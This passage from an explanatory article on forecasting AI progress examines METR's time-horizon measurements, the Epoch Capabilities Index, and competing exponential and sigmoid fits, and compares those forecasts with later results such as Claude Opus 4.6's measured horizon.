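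In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) also tried to predict importance, using papers in optics and quantum physics. Their model forecast which new pairs of concepts would collect a given number of citations within three years, and usually scored above 90%. Much of that success came from predicting which pairs anyone would study at all. When they considered only pairs that researchers went on to study, the model's score on later data fell to about 67% for separating pairs with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer.

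The model's top prediction among pairs that nobody had yet studied was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which Gu and Krenn call a very high-risk bet. The popularity of both subjects probably explains the ranking better than any scientific connection between them.

Links and citations both record what researchers choose to work on and read, so a model trained to predict them forecasts attention. A combination of two AI techniques can attract hundreds of papers without ever improving a model, and a forecast that predicted those papers would still count as a success. Forecasts of attention are still useful to a funder or a conference organiser. They may also help forecast capability, because they show where research effort is going, but the forecaster would need to know how much progress that effort will produce. One way to find out would be to check whether the pairs a model ranked highly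 several years ago led to methods that raised test scores more often than methods from lower-ranked pairs did.

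## Extrapolating capability measures directly

Forecasters can also plot capability itself against time, as people did with chess. The two measures forecasters use most are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both have risen quickly, but forecasters disagree about the shape of the curves.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and keeps the results up to date in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It works as follows:

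1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark as passed or failed. The version it introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks while METR times them. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length.
3. Each AI system attempts every task about six times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task.
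5. The task length at which that curve crosses 50% is the system's time horizon.
6. METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

The success curve in step 4 is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in minutes, α reflects how capable the system is, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, it is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same system's 80% horizon is only 26 minutes, so a published horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

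A model can fail many tasks shorter than its horizon and complete some longer ones, so the horizon isn't the longest task a model can complete, although Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* summarises it that way. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the AI works, since AI systems usually finish much faster than people do.

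### Doubling times and the acceleration of 2024

METR (2026) gives doubling times for both versions of the suite. The last column of the table follows from the revised figures.

| Systems released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite | Growth in a year, revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
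| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth is faster when measured from a later starting year, which suggests that progress sped up around 2024. But the size of the acceleration depends on the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. This lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for the later GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so part of the change in the estimates comes from measuring with different tasks.

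The 196-day figure for the whole period combines old estimates for models from before 2023 with new estimates for later ones, because METR didn't rerun the earlier models on the new tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines results from many benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on a single set of tasks. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain, it relies on item-response theory, the statistics behind many school tests. The theory treats each result as the product of a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty, and estimates both together. In its simplest form,

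ln(p/(1 − p)) = β · (ability − difficulty)

If two models have taken different tests, a third model that took both can connect their scores. But an ECI point has no everyday meaning, while most people can picture a two-hour task.

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 (released in March 2023) a score of 125.8, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) 142.3, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, after which the best score rose about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before.

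Doubling an ECI score means nothing because the scale is arbitrary, but gains in ECI can be converted into doublings of the time horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months. The ratio is similar for the 50% horizon, which rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. That is 5.9 doublings for a gain of 24 ECI points, or about four points per doubling.

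Anthropic has its own version of the index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't fully check that explanation because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

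### The case for a sigmoid

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that METR's data support levelling off about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025.

They also proposed a model with two components, one for the base language model and one for reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. Each component follows its own logistic curve:

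horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. In the fitted version, the base component passes its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning component passes its own on 6 June 2026. Ge and colleagues conclude that progress will level off unless there is another breakthrough of similar size.

A series of S-curves can resemble an exponential when the components are multiplied. To show this, Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a simpler model, the product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows as e^(kt) before the first inflection point and is nearly flat after the last. In between, its growth rate falls as one component after another levels off. Because its growth rate can only fall, the simpler model can't explain why growth sped up in 2024. The fitted model can, because its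 factor 1 + γ₂ · reasoning stays at 1 until reasoning models appear.

The table gives the mean squared errors that Ge and colleagues report, with the square roots added to show the typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, both logistic | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
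| Two components, flexible curves | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, both exponential | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

These errors are in minutes, not logarithms, so the few models with the longest horizons largely determine the ranking. METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, which puts that curve at a disadvantage. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it.

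The last row shows how much the fitting method matters. The model with two exponential components becomes a plain exponential like METR's when γ₂ is zero, so fitting it to minimise this error could not give a larger error than METR's curve. Ge and colleagues fitted it differently, and its error is more than eight times that of METR's curve.

Measuring errors in minutes can also hide a very poor fit to the early models. Ge and colleagues don't report their logistic curve's ceiling, but it must be twice the curve's value at the inflection point. The models released just before and after the inflection date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling is roughly 200 minutes. A logistic curve with that ceiling and inflection point that also passes through the 56 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, gives GPT-4 a horizon of about six seconds.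 METR's estimate was 5.4 minutes, around fifty times as long. This difference is very large on a logarithmic scale, but it is only about five minutes, which is close to the curve's typical error.

METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small changes in early data can greatly change the fitted ceiling. The second reason is stronger, because a logistic curve also shows little slowing early on.

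Later data can show whether the curve from Ge and colleagues was right, but they write that they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

### How both curves did

METR measured a model above the sigmoid's ceiling before Ge and colleagues published. In December 2025 it added a result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 289 minutes on the task suite they used. The 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so that result alone didn't rule out a ceiling of 200 minutes.

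Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is much stronger evidence against the sigmoid. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, more than three times the 200-minute ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower end is well above the ceiling. METR had changed its task suite by then, but that can't easily reconcile the estimate with the sigmoid. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 310 minutes, still slightly below the bottom of the interval.

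The exponential forecast was also far too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes on the revised suite. Doubling that every seven months, the rate in METR's original paper, gives about 190 minutes by February 2026, almost the same as the sigmoid's forecast for that month. The trend would not have reached 12 hours until about March 2027, so Opus 4.6 arrived more than a year ahead of it.

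That test uses only one starting model, so the next table repeats it with other starting models, using horizons from the revised suite and a doubling time of 210 days.

| Starting model | Released | Horizon | Forecast for February 2026 | Opus 4.6 compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.9 hours | 6.2 times as long |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 3.1 hours | 3.8 times |
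| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 5.3 hours | 2.2 times |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 6.5 hours | 1.8 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 6.9 hours | 1.8 times |

Every forecast is too low, but all of them are compared with the same uncertain measurement, the horizon of Opus 4.6. If its true horizon was near the bottom of its interval, the last three forecasts were about right or slightly too high. The starting values are uncertain too. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval of 32 to 106 minutes gives a forecast of 1.7 to 5.5 hours, which just overlaps with the interval for Opus 4.6.

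In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations, lowering recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affecting earlier ones less (METR, 2026). The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the forecasts' starting values come from January's uncorrected table. Correcting them would lower the forecasts slightly and make the exponential look a little worse.

A forecaster who used the recent, faster growth rate would have done better. METR published the 89-day doubling time a few days before Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Starting from Opus 4.5, that rate predicts a time horizon of 9.7 hours for Opus 4.6, within 20% of the measured 12. But the forecast covers only two and a half months, so it is a weak test and doesn't show that an 89-day doubling time will last for years.

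In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, made a longer-term forecast. She calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, but set her median at 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. By early March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, but that judgment may have been premature. Naam cites a later estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If Todd means a 50% success rate, his estimate falls within Cotra's original range, although he inferred it from Anthropic's index instead of testing models on tasks that long.

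The two-component model is harder to judge. Ge and colleagues found that its projections stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then level off, so it too projected a horizon far below that of Opus 4.6. With the base component at its ceiling, the horizon can at most double after the reasoning component's inflection point in June 2026. A horizon that doubled twice after that date would refute the fitted curve, but Ge and colleagues could still attribute the gains to a new breakthrough.

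### When ten times longer isn't ten times harder

METR's line assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relationship in the success curve with a flexible one:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can curve but never decreases, and it is the same for all the systems. The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of the range, except from 2 to 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

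To check that the bend was real, they fitted the curves to some families of related tasks and predicted success on others. Both of their versions had better average scores than the straight-line method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was too small to be sure of.

The best models were crossing the flat stretch in 2024. Their time horizons rose from only a few minutes at the start of the year to about 40 minutes for o1 at the end. A small gain in ability adds a lot of time in this range, so a trend line that begins in 2024 could exaggerate how much progress sped up.

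METR's own estimates may partly avoid this problem. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of each system's underlying ability and rescaled them, the result was unexpectedly almost identical to METR's chart, with an R-squared of 0.996, and matched it better than their own corrected time horizons did. METR's straight-line method uses results from tasks of every length, so the flat stretch has a limited effect on it. The chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

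This result also makes extrapolation to longer tasks less certain. Nobody knows how f behaves beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the suite. If f is flat there, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little gain in ability. If it is steep, horizons could stall while models keep improving.

### Beyond 16 hours

METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable in May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon measurements. The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but the tasks used to measure it have a maximum length. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes. When a model passes nearly all of them, the 50% point lies near or beyond the longest tasks, and a few failures can change the estimate by many hours.

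By early 2026, METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. It had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. If those estimates are too high by a factor of two, the measured horizons of the best models could be too high by nearly as much.

This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. Its upper end is more than 12 times its lower end. That is a gap of 3.6 doublings, or about two years of progress at one doubling every seven months. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

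On 20 November 2026, METR released a new suite with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. That counts against the levelling-off that Ge and colleagues suggested. However, models did worse on tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

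### Test tasks and real research

Forecasting the time horizon means forecasting success on tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have clear success criteria. In METR (2026), one of the method's main developers warned that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. The scale is based on the completion times of people with little background knowledge of each task, whom METR compares to new hires. Someone who already knows the code might finish several times faster.

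Companies have begun to publish results from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents completed its own researchers' tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success was still below 50% on tasks of two to four hours, so the 50% horizon on this work was probably no more than about three hours, roughly a tenth of Todd's estimate. Naam reports that METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold between a generally skilled programmer and a specialist, which could account for most of the difference.

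The rate of improvement was close to the benchmark trend. The second group of tasks is about twice as long as the first, so the difference in success between them shows the effect of one doubling in length. On the log-odds scale used for METR's success curve, the gains over the seven months from March to October equal 1.5 to 2.8 doublings, which would put the doubling time between 2.5 and 4.6 months. Four percentages are too few for a precise estimate, but they don't suggest that performance on real work is falling further behind the benchmarks.

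Naam reaches the opposite conclusion from the 80% horizon. He puts it at about nine minutes for Google's internal tasks and 16 minutes for OpenAI's. Estimates from the ECI and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates imply.

Bad tasks affect an 80% standard more than a 50% one, though. If one request in ten is impossible or too vague to complete, an agent must succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, but at only 56% to reach 50%. Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure for this, but the adjustment is an estimate. His result is a good reason not to assume that an 80% horizon on METR's tasks applies to office work, but it is weaker evidence that progress on real work has been slow.

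### The same weaknesses as a count, and some new ones

Forecasters who measure capability directly don't have to infer it from counts of research output, but they still face most of the other problems with those counts, and some of these problems are worse for direct measures.

Time horizons are much harder to measure than papers are to count. METR's time-horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% when the task suite changed, while arXiv's total of computer science papers for 2019 rose by 2% between two versions of its statistics. METR's revised trend also relies on only 11 leading models, while arXiv has decades of monthly totals.

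The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year for both paper counts and time horizons. The longest estimate was about 1.6 times the shortest for computer science papers on arXiv, and 2.2 times the shortest for time horizons on the revised suite. Because horizons double in months instead of years, a large gap between forecasts also appears much sooner.

When METR replaces its tasks, the meaning of a time horizon changes, much as the meaning of a patent count changes when "AI patent" is redefined. METR can reduce this problem by running older models on the new tasks, but only while those models are still available. People can also inflate paper counts by splitting results into more papers, and time horizons by training models for the test.

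A forecast for February 2027 is still very uncertain. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a seven-month doubling time gives 39 hours, or about one working week, while an 89-day doubling time gives 209 hours, more than five working weeks. Including the interval around the starting value widens the range to between 17 and about 1,150 hours. Even this range holds only if growth remains exponential and an hour of task length means the same thing at 200 hours as at two.
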